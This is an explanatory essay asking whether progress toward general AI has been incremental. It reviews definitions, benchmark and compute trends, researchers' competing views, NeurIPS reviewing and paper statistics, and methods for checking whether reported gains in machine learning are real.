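# Has recent progress toward general AI been incremental?

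## What the question asks and what would count as an answer

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a machine that could match people across most or all kinds of intellectual work. Researchers have hoped to build one since the 1950s, and several of the largest AI companies now say this is their goal. They do not agree on what would qualify. Musser points out in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that AGI arrived several years ago by some older definitions, while by others today's systems still lack essential faculties.

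A separate dispute is whether AI gains general ability through many small improvements or through sudden leaps. Some people believe a leap has already happened. The answer affects how much warning society gets, but even small steps can leave little warning if they follow each other quickly.

### Narrow and general systems

A system has narrow capability when its skill covers one task or a family of similar tasks. A chess program is the standard example. Its programmers gave it a way to represent the board, the rules for legal moves and a method for scoring positions, none of which helps it play draughts or complete a tax return. An image classifier is also narrow, though less obviously so. Its developers train it on many photographs, each labelled from a fixed list, until it can assign one of those labels to a new photograph. It may tell dog breeds apart better than most people can, but it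 cannot count the dogs, and it cannot recognise a breed missing from the list until someone collects examples and trains it again.

General capability is the ability to do many different tasks, including tasks nobody prepared the system for. It is separate from how well the system does them. As Musser explains, a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, whereas the first large language models (programs trained on huge amounts of text to produce more text) were general but barely articulate. People often confuse generality with skill level when they talk about AGI. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that many now use the term to mean superintelligence, or even consciousness.

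Language models blur the line between specialised and general AI. A language model practises one task, predicting the next word, so by that measure it is as specialised as a chess engine. But predicting the next word of a physics lecture or a divorce petition takes considerable knowledge of physics or divorce, and a user can put almost any request into words. In a 2023 essay, Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued that AGI had already arrived because the models of the day could do things that nobody had directly trained them to do.

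Andrew Ng, the founder of DeepLearning.AI, accepts about half of this. In *Large Language Models Are General — But Not That General*, Ng (2025) grants that the models are far more general than programs that predict house prices or play Go, but thinks they are far less general than people. He writes that a model trained on the whole public web still struggled to write in styles that many editors could manage, or to use simple websites reliably. His remark about websites is now dated, because less than nine months later OpenAI made computer use a main selling point of its GPT-6 Astra model. Forlini (2026), who reported this in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*, adds that for most people computer use by AI is still not a normal part of working at a computer.

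The definition is hard to apply because of the word "prepared". A developer who builds practice material for 500 tasks will get a model with an impressive range, and a checklist of those tasks will show breadth. Much of the disagreement about general capability is about whether such a model can also do a task it had no practice material for.

### How a language model gets its abilities

In AI, a model is a large set of numbers (parameters) plus a procedure that uses them to turn an input into an output. Training means adjusting those numbers, and for language models it has two main stages.

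In pretraining, developers run an enormous body of text through the model and adjust the parameters so that it gives a higher probability to whichever token, a word or piece of a word, actually comes next. Prediction loss measures how far it still falls short on text it has not seen:

loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(actual next token)

Here N is the number of tokens in the text and p is the probability the model gave to each correct token. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. If a model always gives the correct token a probability of 1/8, its loss is ln 8, or 2.08, and its perplexity is 8, the same as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. If the probability rises to 1/7, the loss falls to 1.95. Researchers often compare methods by perplexity because training directly reduces it, although it isn't why people buy models. The comparison is valid only if the models are tested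 on the same text, split into tokens in the same way.

Reinforcement learning after pretraining works by trial and error. The model attempts a task, and a program or a person scores the attempt. Training then makes the behaviour that scored well more likely. Ng describes developers building many "RL gyms", simulated environments in which a model practises a narrow set of tasks. A gym for web browsing might contain a copy of an airline's site and a check on whether the model booked the right flight.

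Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). A common estimate for pretraining is six operations per parameter per token, so pretraining a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Researchers compare finished models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. ARC-AGI-2, for example, is a set of abstract visual puzzles designed to resist memorisation.

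### Step size, smoothness and speed

People who call progress "incremental" may mean that each step is small, that the curve is smooth, or that progress is slow overall. Progress can easily fit one of these meanings without fitting another, as three imaginary histories can illustrate. In each, some measure of ability starts at 1 and a new model comes out every four months.

| Month | Steady growth | One leap | Acceleration |
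|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.26 | 1.26 |
| 8 | 4 | 1.59 | 1.59 |
| 12 | 8 | 16 | 2 |
| 16 | 16 | 20.2 | 4 |
| 20 | 32 | 25.4 | 8 |
| 24 | 64 | 32 | 16 |

Under steady growth, the quantity doubles every four months, so it is eight times larger after a year and 64 times larger after two. This is extremely fast but not abrupt, because anyone who had the first three values could have predicted the rest. On a logarithmic chart, where equal distances stand for equal ratios, the points lie on a straight line. Such progress is incremental in the sense worth keeping, that is, it consists of many steps, each close to what one would have predicted from the earlier trend.

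In the history with one leap, the quantity doubles only once a year, except at month 12, when a model reaches 16 instead of the 2 expected from the trend. The gap is three doublings, which would have taken three years at the old rate, so the leap is a discontinuity. Even so, the quantity ends at half the level it reached under steady growth.

In the acceleration column, the doubling time drops from twelve months to four after the first year and stays there. No single model is a dramatic outlier. The model at month 16 scores 4, compared with about 2.5 on the old trend, which puts it eight months ahead of that trend. From that result alone, an observer could not tell whether it was a modest one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

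The size of each step also depends on how often people observe progress. If the company with steady growth released only every third model, its customers would see an eightfold improvement once a year, even though the underlying growth rate was the same. Axios reports in *“Welcome to the AGI era,” OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called GPT-6 Astra a "generational leap". Astra could fit that description whether it is above the earlier trend or on it.

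People in this debate combine these properties in ways that the single word hides. Ng describes steps that are small and laborious, but expects them to "continue to drive rapid progress". He calls the progress "piecemeal", which adds a property missing from the table, how widely each gain spreads. Work on healthcare data, for example, may do little for a model's web browsing. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, stresses smoothness. He writes in *The Adolescence of Technology* that there has been a "smooth, unyielding increase" in cognitive capabilities behind the public's swings between talk of walls and talk of breakthroughs, and he describes this increase as exponential. Lockwood, commenting on that essay, calls the trend jagged at the micro level and smooth at the macro level. He compares it with Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip, which he thinks survived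 partly because people kept reinterpreting it. His warning is fair, since a curve can look smooth because someone keeps choosing what to plot.

### Five things that can be said to progress

Step size, smoothness and speed are always properties of some particular quantity, and discussions of AI progress slide between at least five.

*Published ideas* are the new methods that researchers describe in papers. Machine learning researchers publish mainly at peer-reviewed conferences such as NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. A step here is what one paper adds to earlier work. Papers only partly reflect what goes into the strongest models, because companies keep much of their work to themselves. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.2 in December 2025, DeepLearning.AI's newsletter, The Batch (2025), listed GPT-5.2's parameter counts, architectures, training data and methods as undisclosed.

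*Inputs* are the training compute, data, money and staff time that developers use. According to Forlini, OpenAI told reporters that Astra involved its largest training run "by far" and its first pretraining on more than 100,000 GPUs, the chips that do most of the computation in training, at its Stargate site in Texas. Inputs can grow at a steady rate while what they produce grows faster, slower or not at all.

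*Test scores* are the most familiar measure and probably the most misleading. On ARC-AGI-2, according to The Batch, GPT-5.2 Thinking scored 52.9 percent, roughly triple the 17.6 percent of GPT-5.1 Thinking. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, GPT-5.2 scored 73 and GPT-5.1 scored 70. The newer model ran at a higher reasoning setting in both comparisons. The same release therefore looks like a large advance or a small one depending on the test. Progress also looks different when measured by cost. On the older ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, a score of 88 percent had cost roughly $4,500 per task a year earlier, and GPT-5.2 Pro reached 90.5 percent for about $12. A plot of scores would show almost no change over a year in which the cost per task fell about 390-fold.

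Scoring rules can also make steady improvement look like a jump. Suppose a task takes 50 steps and one mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 90 percent of the time, independently of the others, finishes the task in 0.5 percent of attempts. At 99 percent per step it finishes 61 percent of the time, and at 99.9 percent, 95 percent of the time. Each improvement cut the error rate per step by a factor of ten, but the first one alone raised the score on the whole task from almost zero to 61 percent.

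*Breadth* is the range of tasks that one system can handle. A model that gains twenty points on competition mathematics but improves at nothing else has not gained breadth.

*Useful work* is what people get done with the systems. Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that in four years models went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. Ben Goertzel, one of the researchers who took up the cause of AGI in the 1990s, made a more modest claim to Musser. He said Astra does nothing that he could not do himself, but it does it faster, so he gets more done. Useful work depends on price, reliability and office habits as well as ability. It can lag behind test scores for years, but it can also increase suddenly once checking a model's output takes less work than doing the job by hand.

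We can check whether progress has been incremental only after specifying the quantity, the period and the earlier trend it should have followed. The claim may well be true of training compute and false of a particular benchmark over the same two years.

### Who holds what

The people most often quoted on this question fall into three camps, with some overlap. Many of them have a stake in the answer because they run companies that sell the current models or start-ups that hope to replace those models.

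Ng is among those who see the work as piecemeal. In his account, early language models became general with little effort because the open web covers so many subjects. Progress got harder once developers had used up nearly all of that text. A laboratory that wants a model to do well in a particular area of finance now has to find or generate data for it, then clean, deduplicate and paraphrase that data. Skills such as web browsing also require training environments, known as gyms. Ng rejects both the idea that this leads to AGI in just a few years and the idea that language models are good only for demonstrations. He expects many more years of hard work, though he thinks a breakthrough could make the process less piecemeal. His position would weaken if models began to do well in fields where nobody had done this kind of preparation.

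By the spring of 2025, sceptics were arguing online for a harsher version, that the steps are slow as well as small. They described the improvements from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 and from GPT-4 to o3-mini as moderate, saw little effect on firms' productivity, and forecast that at the start of 2030 AGI would neither exist nor be close. They also cited leading models' scores on ARC-AGI-2, which were then below 5 percent. By December 2025 the best score The Batch reported was 54.2 percent, so that evidence no longer holds, but the forecast date is still three years away.

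Other researchers say current methods lack an essential ingredient. Transformer, in *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, quotes Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist: "We are not going to get to human-level AI just by scaling LLMs." Scaling means making models bigger and training them on more data with more compute. LeCun wants a system that predicts a compressed, abstract description of what happens next instead of the exact words or pixels, paired with a second system that acts and learns from the consequences. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, divides recent history into an age of research from 2012 to 2020 and an age of scaling from 2020 to 2025, after which, he says, "it's back to the age of research again, just with big computers."

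Much of this group's case rests on how little experience people need to learn a skill. The Transformer article contrasts the 50 supervised hours that a learner driver in Florida must log with the more than 200 million miles that Waymo's driving software has covered on real roads, plus billions in simulation. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, made a similar complaint about language models, telling Musser that a truly intelligent system would have read far less than a person and would learn better. This view is compatible with smooth past progress, since scores could rise steadily for years and then level off short of general ability until someone supplied the missing idea. The Transformer article concedes that there is little hard evidence so far that the gains from scaling are running out.

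Others think a threshold is near or has already been passed. Amodei avoids the term AGI and writes of "powerful AI", meaning a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, able to work alone for days or weeks on a task, and running in millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. In January 2026 he thought it might be as little as one to two years away, or considerably further. He argued that if exponential progress continued, which he called uncertain, AI would surpass people at essentially everything within a few years. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) said that since roughly that summer AI had been advancing "drastically faster", mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. He was now claiming that progress had accelerated, as he had predicted in January, rather than continued on a steady exponential. In November,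 *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) added that AI was surpassing human capabilities "in domain after domain". *When AI builds itself*, from his company Anthropic, says that the end point of AI helping to build AI, a system that designs its own successor without people, is not yet here and not inevitable.

Brockman has come closest to announcing that AGI has arrived. He closed the press briefing for Astra on 3 September 2026 with the words "Welcome to the AGI era", Axios reported, and said that he personally believes OpenAI has reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra meets the definition. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, citing The New Stack, reports that Brockman now calls AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing". According to Forlini, Brockman told reporters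 that he had once expected AGI to come in one big moment, but that it had come in bits and pieces.

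## What the papers and researchers at the large conferences show

Published ideas are the easiest of the five quantities to inspect, since anyone can read the papers. The three leading general conferences in machine learning are NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems), ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning) and ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations). A common complaint about all three is that the typical paper changes one part of a known method and reports a slightly better score. Even if that is true, AI itself may not advance in equally small steps.

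### How the conferences choose papers

All three conferences use double-blind peer review, in which authors and reviewers do not learn each other's names. At NeurIPS, volunteer reviewers score each paper, an area chair weighs their reviews against the authors' reply, and a senior area chair oversees the decision. ICML and ICLR work similarly, although ICLR posts its submissions and reviews online during the process. The NeurIPS (2026) main track handbook limits the body of a submission to nine pages.

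*Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (NeurIPS, 2025) reports that the main track received 21,575 valid submissions, up from 9,467 in 2020, and accepted 5,290 (24.52 percent). The 20,518 reviewers and 1,663 area chairs included more newcomers than usual. The program chairs admit that growth has made decisions noisier. They noticed, for instance, that some reviewers raised their scores just to end an argument with authors, then stayed silent or critical when the area chair asked them privately. Acceptance is a rough guide to a paper's quality and a less reliable one to how much it will matter in ten years.

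NeurIPS does not require papers to beat an earlier score. Authors can submit theory, or a careful account of why something failed. In 2026 they could also label a paper "Concept & Feasibility", a category for highly novel ideas too large to validate in a single paper (NeurIPS, 2026). But the organisers set a high bar for that category and for negative results, and expected most submissions to fall under "General".

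Peer review pushes researchers towards small steps because these are easier to check. Most papers that propose a method compare it with a baseline, meaning an existing method tested on the same task. A baseline might score 90 after years of tuning. One group changes a single component and gets 90.8. Another tries a completely different approach and gets 84, although three more years of work would take it to 97. The first paper is easy to judge because it uses the same data, changes one thing and reports a higher score, though other researchers might not be able to reproduce the gain. The second looks like a failure, and a reviewer can't tell from nine pages that the approach would eventually do better. A doctoral student who needs two or three accepted papers to get a job therefore has reason to choose the first kind of project.

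This argument about incentives is hard to quantify because the ambitious papers that people decided not to write leave no record. Still, it gives a reason to expect small steps in the literature even if larger ones were available.

### Counting papers about AGI

The Atlantic reported that two of the 5,630 papers in the poster sessions at NeurIPS 2025, or about 0.04 percent, had AGI in the title. The field's richest companies, by contrast, say they are building AGI. (The total is higher than the main track's 5,290, probably because the poster sessions also included two smaller tracks, for datasets and for position papers.)

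Counting papers that mention AGI measures only vocabulary, though. The topic list in NeurIPS's *Call For Papers 2026* does not mention AGI, but it includes generalisation and multi-task learning, language models, robotics and reinforcement learning. A paper that helps one model handle ten more kinds of task is work on generality, whatever its title. Word counts are unreliable even for a popular subject. Paper Copilot's *NeurIPS 2025 Venue Overview*, a tally of the conference's papers, lists "Large Language Models" as a keyword on 201 of them and "LLM" on 137, so a search for either label alone would miss many papers on the subject.

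Researchers who want to study general intelligence under that name have had their own, much smaller conference series since 2008, and some of the papers missing from NeurIPS presumably go there. But the most general systems now in use came out of mainstream work on language modelling, whose papers rarely mentioned AGI. Paper titles at either venue would therefore have been a poor guide to which research was leading to more general systems.

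The Atlantic also cited an informal survey of 115 people at NeurIPS 2025. According to *My hobby*, by nablatheta, who ran the survey, it began a year earlier with a bet among friends that half the people at the world's biggest gathering of AI researchers would not know what AGI is. In 2024, nablatheta stopped 38 people in the conference hall and asked them what the letters stood for. Only 24 of them (63 percent) knew, and one guess was "Amazon general intelligence". The 2025 survey repeated the exercise with more people.

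Many readers found the 2024 result hard to believe, and some suspected that people who disliked the term were pretending not to know it. The surveyor thought the people who said no seemed confused rather than dismissive, and excluded two who said yes but walked off before spelling out the term. Even if we treat people stopped in a corridor as a random sample, the 38 responses give a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 47 to 77 percent. The survey is decent evidence that many working researchers do not organise their thinking around AGI, but it is no evidence about whether their work leads there.

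For NeurIPS 2026, there are figures on volume but little information on content. The Munich Center for Machine Learning, or MCML (2026), had 94 papers in the main track, and Mila (2026), an AI institute in Quebec, had more than 90 at the main conference. NeurIPS (2026) accepted 102 of 454 valid workshop proposals and split the workshops between Sydney, Paris and Atlanta. Computer Vision Foundation's *CVPR 2026 Fields 16,000+ Paper Submissions on Technical Advances in AI* (2026) reports 16,092 submissions to the leading computer vision conference, 24 percent more than in 2025.

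A political dispute could also distort comparisons between the NeurIPS programmes of 2025 and 2026. In March 2026 several Chinese scientific societies called for a boycott because the conference's new handbook barred submissions from institutions on a US sanctions list. NeurIPS apologised within days and changed the text. By then, according to Global Times' *Top AI conference NeurIPS issues apology for following US sanctions policy*, the China Association for Science and Technology had said it would stop funding scholars to attend and would not count the conference's 2026 papers as representative work in its evaluations. A fall in papers on a topic that Chinese groups dominate might therefore reflect only the dispute, not a change in the science.

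### How benchmarks narrowed the field

AI researchers did not always judge work by its scores. Koch and Peterson (2024) traced how this habit took hold in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*. They interviewed 45 people, including researchers trained in the early AI groups and officials who had introduced formal testing at DARPA, the US defence research agency. They also analysed 90,000 papers that 14 leading AI venues published between 1993 and 2018.

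In their account, AI researchers spent the first three decades in rival schools with no agreed way to settle arguments. Some wanted programs that reasoned by formal logic, some wanted to imitate human problem-solving, and a few wanted to imitate the brain. DARPA gave large grants to a small circle of people and asked for little in return. Without a common test, researchers demonstrated their theories on toy problems, such as stacking simulated blocks, and assumed that success would carry over to harder problems, which it rarely did. Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, an early machine translation researcher, called this assumption the fallacy of the first step, and the computer scientist Stuart Dreyfus compared it to saying that the first primate to climb a tree was on its way to the moon.

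When funding collapsed in the late 1980s, DARPA began choosing tasks with obvious military or commercial value, such as translation and object recognition, and had everyone work on the same example data. The method that predicted most accurately won. Researchers no longer had to agree about the nature of intelligence, newcomers could see at once what counted as a contribution, and officials could see what they were paying for.

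Koch and Peterson claim that the field's "most dramatic progress" came after it gave up control of its own agenda in this way, and largely because it did. The timing is clear, but the cause is harder to establish, since computers became far more powerful and the internet filled with usable data over the same decades, and no second AI field kept the old arrangement for comparison. Koch and Peterson also give computing power and data a large role. They argue that deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, took over in the 2010s because it benefited more than its rivals from big datasets and faster chips, not because of any major intellectual advance.

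To measure how far deep learning had taken over, the researchers searched titles, abstracts and topic labels for keywords tied to five approaches to AI. They then estimated how the rate of new papers on each approach changed over time, using a statistical method that identifies when a rate really shifted. They conclude that deep learning grew at the expense of the alternatives, and call the result a monoculture, after the farming practice of planting only one high-yielding crop. This is a good measure of what AI researchers were working on, but it depends on papers naming their approach, and the data stop in 2018, before the large language models that now dominate the argument.

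On this history, the incentives that lead researchers to write cautious papers may have made the field as a whole faster. The next group can copy a gain of 0.8 points on a shared test and build on it by the following spring, which was not possible with a brilliant theory written in a rival school's private vocabulary. So small published steps and rapid progress can go together, and may even depend on each other. Koch and Peterson think the drawback is that benchmarks discourage exploration beyond ever-larger models. If LeCun and Sutskever are right that an ingredient is missing, the field is poorly set up to find it.

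### What researchers expect, and how well they forecast

Many researchers think current approaches to AI are missing something. In 2025 a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, surveyed 475 people, of whom 67 percent worked in academia and 19 percent in companies. According to *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*, 76 percent of respondents said that scaling up current AI approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI. Given a choice, 77 percent put designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit ahead of pursuing AGI directly.

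People often read too much into the 76 percent figure. Someone who chose "unlikely" over "very unlikely" may well have had a probability of 10 or 20 percent in mind, which is high for something that would matter so much. "Current approaches" is also vague. A respondent who took it to mean pretraining ever-larger models on ever more text might not have counted the reinforcement learning that developers now add afterwards, while a developer would. The question was also about whether a method is sufficient to reach a distant goal, so a respondent could expect scaling to fall short of AGI and still expect it to deliver large, fast improvements for another five years.

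The sample also matters, though the direction of its effect is less obvious. Academics have less at stake in the success of current models than company staff do, but they also see less of what companies have built and not released.

Forecasts of specific results are easier to check than opinions about AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, along with superforecasters (people with unusually good records in forecasting tournaments). In 2026 it said that, based on recent benchmark results, its median expert appeared to be substantially underestimating progress. This should lower confidence in cautious expert forecasts for the next year or two. It weakens the AAAI result less, because models could keep beating benchmark forecasts and still lack any general ability the benchmarks don't measure.

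Forecasters' underestimates of AI progress don't show that AI has been advancing in leaps, because growth can be smooth and still be faster than they expected.

Some forecasts are hard to score. For one question about how fast AI would develop, the institute asked its panel to predict what percentage of panel members would, in December 2030, pick each of several scenarios as the best match. A prediction about that vote is different from the forecaster's own probability that a scenario will happen, and there is no obvious way to convert one into the other.

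### From small papers to small progress

TechRadar's *AGI is a pipe dream until we solve one big problem* (2025), written during NeurIPS 2025, leaps from what researchers were saying at the conference to a conclusion about AGI. It reports that researchers there all agreed that scaling was no longer delivering meaningful returns, and that the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4 increasingly looked like a one-off, but it names none of them. In the same month, GPT-5.2 made its large gain on ARC-AGI-2 and its small one on the Artificial Analysis index. Even if the article captured the mood at the conference correctly, that mood is weak evidence about what the next model will do.

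Most papers plausibly make small improvements. But even if progress is the sum of what papers contribute, it does not follow that progress consists of small improvements, because a few papers may account for most of it.

A typical paper could be a poor guide to overall progress, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose that of the 5,290 papers in the main track of NeurIPS 2025, ten each double training efficiency and the other 5,280 each improve it by 0.01 percent. Suppose also that all the gains multiply together, which real ones often don't. The 5,280 small papers then improve efficiency by a factor of 1.7, and the ten large ones by a factor of 1,024. On a logarithmic scale, the ten account for 93 percent of the advance. A reader who picked 100 papers at random would have an 83 percent chance of missing all ten and concluding that there was little progress.

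The conference tries to pick out its best work. Paper Copilot counts 77 papers from 2025 that earned a talk and 683 "spotlights", against 4,515 ordinary posters. But committees choose them before anyone has had time to build on the papers, and a paper's initial results can be a poor guide to what its idea will lead to. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, was introduced in a 2017 NeurIPS paper, *Attention Is All You Need*, by Ashish Vaswani and colleagues at Google. Its main result was an improvement of about two points on a standard test of machine translation. This was a good result, but it was a measured gain over a baseline and didn't indicate that the design would lead to programs that could discuss subjects such as divorce law.

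So the first objection is right as far as it goes, and we can infer very little about the size of the important steps from the size of the median paper. But a leap in ideas doesn't imply a leap in ability, because a radically new idea can take half a century to have its effect, and then only as fast as the hardware allows. Neural networks are the clearest case. The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt was demonstrating a simple one, the perceptron, in the 1950s, to excited coverage in *Science*. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that perceptrons could not solve a class of simple problems. By Koch and Peterson's account, neural networks took over AI only in the 2010s, once there was enough data and the chips were good enough.

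Conversely, a company sometimes saves up many small improvements for one release that feels like a leap. In either case, the mix of small and large advances in papers does not determine whether capabilities improve gradually or in jumps.

### What the laboratories keep to themselves

The second objection is that the papers may leave out the work that matters most. After visiting NeurIPS 2025, a conference of 29,000 people, boristhebrave (2025), in *My Trip to NeurIPS 2025*, noted that attendees were not seeing the commercial side of AI and that most of the research was half a year out of date. The second remark is easy to confirm from the calendar. For the 2026 conference, authors had to submit full papers by 6 May, heard back on 24 September and presented in December, so the experiments were at least seven months old before anyone stood beside the poster. (Many authors post their papers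 online earlier, which helps.)

How much the companies hold back is much harder to establish, but they do still publish. Google said that its researchers had 175 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, according to IntuitionLabs, a software vendor that summarised the conference. That would be about 3 percent of the main track if all of them were in it, and it is slightly fewer than the institutes MCML and Mila had between them a year later. Neither institute sells a leading model, so a laboratory's share of the conference's papers is evidently a poor measure of how much frontier work it does.

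The most useful figure would be the fraction of a company's important findings that it publishes, but counts of accepted papers can't supply it because they leave out unpublished findings. Disclosures about particular models are more informative. OpenAI, for example, has not disclosed how it built GPT-5.2. A company could have hundreds of papers accepted in a year and still not explain how it built its most debated product. The available figures indicate a real but partial gap between what companies find and what they publish, but the size of that gap is unknown.

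It is also unclear whether the unpublished work would make progress look more or less incremental. If companies are hiding a few major discoveries, progress is less incremental than the public record suggests. If they are mostly hiding data preparation, practice environments and thousands of small adjustments, it is even more incremental. Ng's description of how developers extend a model's skills one area at a time favours the second possibility. So does the fact that a long list of minor tricks is easier to keep secret than one big idea that a departing employee can quickly explain, though neither point is conclusive. Unpublished methods can still affect a released model's scores, price or speed, so testing the models can reveal advances that a survey of papers would miss.

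## Checking whether published improvements are real

Testing can also show that a published improvement isn't real. If a paper reports a score of 90.8 against a baseline's 90, the new method may be better, but the researchers may also have spent longer adjusting it than the old one, had a lucky run, or published the best of several comparisons. Readers can't tell which from the score alone, so someone has to repeat the comparison under stricter conditions.

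### How to re-test a gain

The re-tester first gives both methods the same data and the same size and type of network, and changes only what the paper claims to improve. Otherwise the gain could come from a better dataset or a newer network rather than from the new method. If the paper introduced several changes together, the re-tester runs an ablation, which means removing them one at a time to see which ones matter.

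Both methods then get the same tuning budget, so that the search for good hyperparameters is equally thorough for each. Hyperparameters are settings that the developer chooses before training, such as the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the model's parameters. Researchers tend to try many settings for their own method and copy the baseline's from an old paper, which makes the baseline look worse than it is. Using identical settings for both methods isn't fair either, because values that suit one can ruin the other.

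The next step is to repeat every run with several random seeds. A seed is a number that fixes the random choices in a run, such as the model's starting parameters, the order of the training data, or the words a language model samples. Repeated runs show how much the score varies by chance.

Researchers should use separate validation data to choose settings and leave the test set untouched until the end. If they look at test scores while they are still choosing, they will pick settings that happen to suit those particular questions.

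Finally, the re-tester puts an interval around the difference between the two methods. An interval from −3 to +8 points means that the new method could easily be worse. It is better to measure the difference seed by seed than to put a separate interval around each score, because two methods that share seeds and data often rise and fall together:

Var(X − Y) = Var(X) + Var(Y) − 2 Cov(X, Y)

Here X and Y are the two scores. The more they move together, the larger their covariance and the less noise in their difference.

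### How much luck can contribute

Suppose a model answers half the questions correctly on a 30-question test. The standard error of its score is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 30) = 0.091

or about 9 points. A gain of 3 points is one extra correct answer. If two models take the test independently, the standard error of the difference is about 13 points, and the 95 percent interval around a 3-point gain runs from −22 to +28. The test would need about 2,100 questions before a gain of that size stood out, though fewer if the two models tend to fail on the same ones. Running more seeds only partly helps. It gives a precise score on those 30 questions, but the models might compare differently on another 30.

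Publishing only the best results makes the problem worse. Suppose 20 groups each invent a method, all 20 methods are equally good, and each group tests its own once. The best of the 20 will score about 1.9 standard errors too high, which is 17 points on the 30-question test and still 3 points on a test with 1,000 questions. If only that result is published, readers see an improvement that will, on average, disappear on new questions, even if nobody cheated.

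The same thing can happen inside a single project. In *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) calculated what happens when a program keeps proposing changes to an AI system and accepts any change that beats the current score. If it tries 99 changes and none of them helps, it will still accept about four, and the final score will be about 2.5 standard errors above the first. This assumes that the errors in the scores are independent. When all the candidates answer the same questions, their errors are correlated and the false gain is smaller.

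### Small gains from a few runs

Many groups can afford only about three training runs per method. *When +1% Is Not Enough* (Du, 2025) proposes a procedure for this situation. The researcher trains the old and new methods with each seed and records the difference in their results. A bootstrap then resamples these differences many times to compute an interval for their average. In a second test, the researcher repeatedly flips the signs of the differences at random, because positive and negative differences would be equally likely if the new method changed nothing. The p-value is how often the resulting average is at least as far from zero as the real one. The researcher may claim an improvement only if the whole interval is above zero and the p-value is below 0.05.

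Du tried this on small image and text classifiers with three seeds. In one image experiment, a single run showed a gain of 1.88 points, but the average over three seeds was 1.02, with an interval from −1.26 to 2.25. In a news classification experiment, the average gain was 1.03 points, with an interval from 0.76 to 1.20. The news classification gain had a p-value of 0.003 in a conventional t-test, but it failed Du's rule, as did every other gain in the study.

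No gain could have passed the test with three seeds. Three differences have only eight possible combinations of signs, and at least two of those will always be as extreme as the real result, so the p-value can't fall below 0.25. Du suggests that the procedure can detect moderate gains with five seeds or more, but the lowest possible p-value with five is 0.0625, and it takes six to get below 0.05. Du's check for false alarms was also too easy, because it trained the same model twice with the same seed and predictably found no difference. The pairing is worth copying, but the blanket rejections at three seeds don't show whether those gains were real.

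### The earlier re-evaluations

Researchers had been complaining about weak comparisons for years. *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (Lipton and Steinhardt, 2018) described four bad habits: presenting speculation as explanation, failing to identify what caused a gain, using mathematics to impress, and misusing language. Misusing language can create apparent progress by itself. For example, "reading comprehension", once a grand challenge of AI, had come to mean accurate predictions on particular datasets.

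The second habit, proposing several changes at once without checking which one improved the results, matters most for re-testing. Lipton and Steinhardt argued that authors do this because reviewers reward novelty. They cited Melis and colleagues, who re-tested a series of improvements credited to new network designs and found that better tuning explained the gains. When every design was tuned equally carefully, the LSTM, which had hardly changed since 1997, performed best. Lipton and Steinhardt meant to start a debate and took their examples from their own work and that of researchers they admired, so their paper doesn't show how common the habits were.

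Other studies examined whole subfields. *Are We Really Making Much Progress?* (Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach, 2019) covers recommender systems, which suggest products or films. Of 18 neural network methods from leading conferences, only seven could be reproduced with reasonable effort, and simple older techniques often beat six of those.

*What is the State of Neural Network Pruning?* (Blalock, Gonzalez Ortiz et al., 2020) reviewed 81 papers on pruning, which removes parameters from a network to make it smaller and reduce the computation it needs. The review found that the published results did not show which method was best. More than a quarter of the papers made no comparison with any earlier pruning method, and about another quarter compared against only one. The papers used 195 different pairings of dataset and network, and the most popular pairing appeared in only 22 papers.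 Some researchers had reinvented techniques from 1989. Pruning clearly worked, but nobody could say how much it had improved in three decades. A follow-up, *Why is the State of Neural Network Pruning so Confusing?* (Wang, Qin et al., 2023), reported that several papers had also used badly chosen hyperparameters.

In metric learning, researchers train a network to place similar images close together, for uses such as image search. In *A Metric Learning Reality Check* (2020), Musgrave, Belongie and Lim examined papers from the previous four years, which often claimed to have more than doubled the accuracy of older methods. They found that many of the comparisons were unfair. One widely cited paper compared its method, which used the ResNet50 network, with methods that used the weaker GoogleNet. In most papers, researchers had also chosen their settings by looking at test scores. When Musgrave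 and colleagues gave every method the same network and tuned each one on validation data, most performed about equally well.

### Reasoning models on a 30-question test

Developers of reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, often report scores on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran nine small open models on these problems with 20 random seeds each and found that scores could vary by up to 15 points between seeds. Running the same model on different computers changed its score by up to 8 points.

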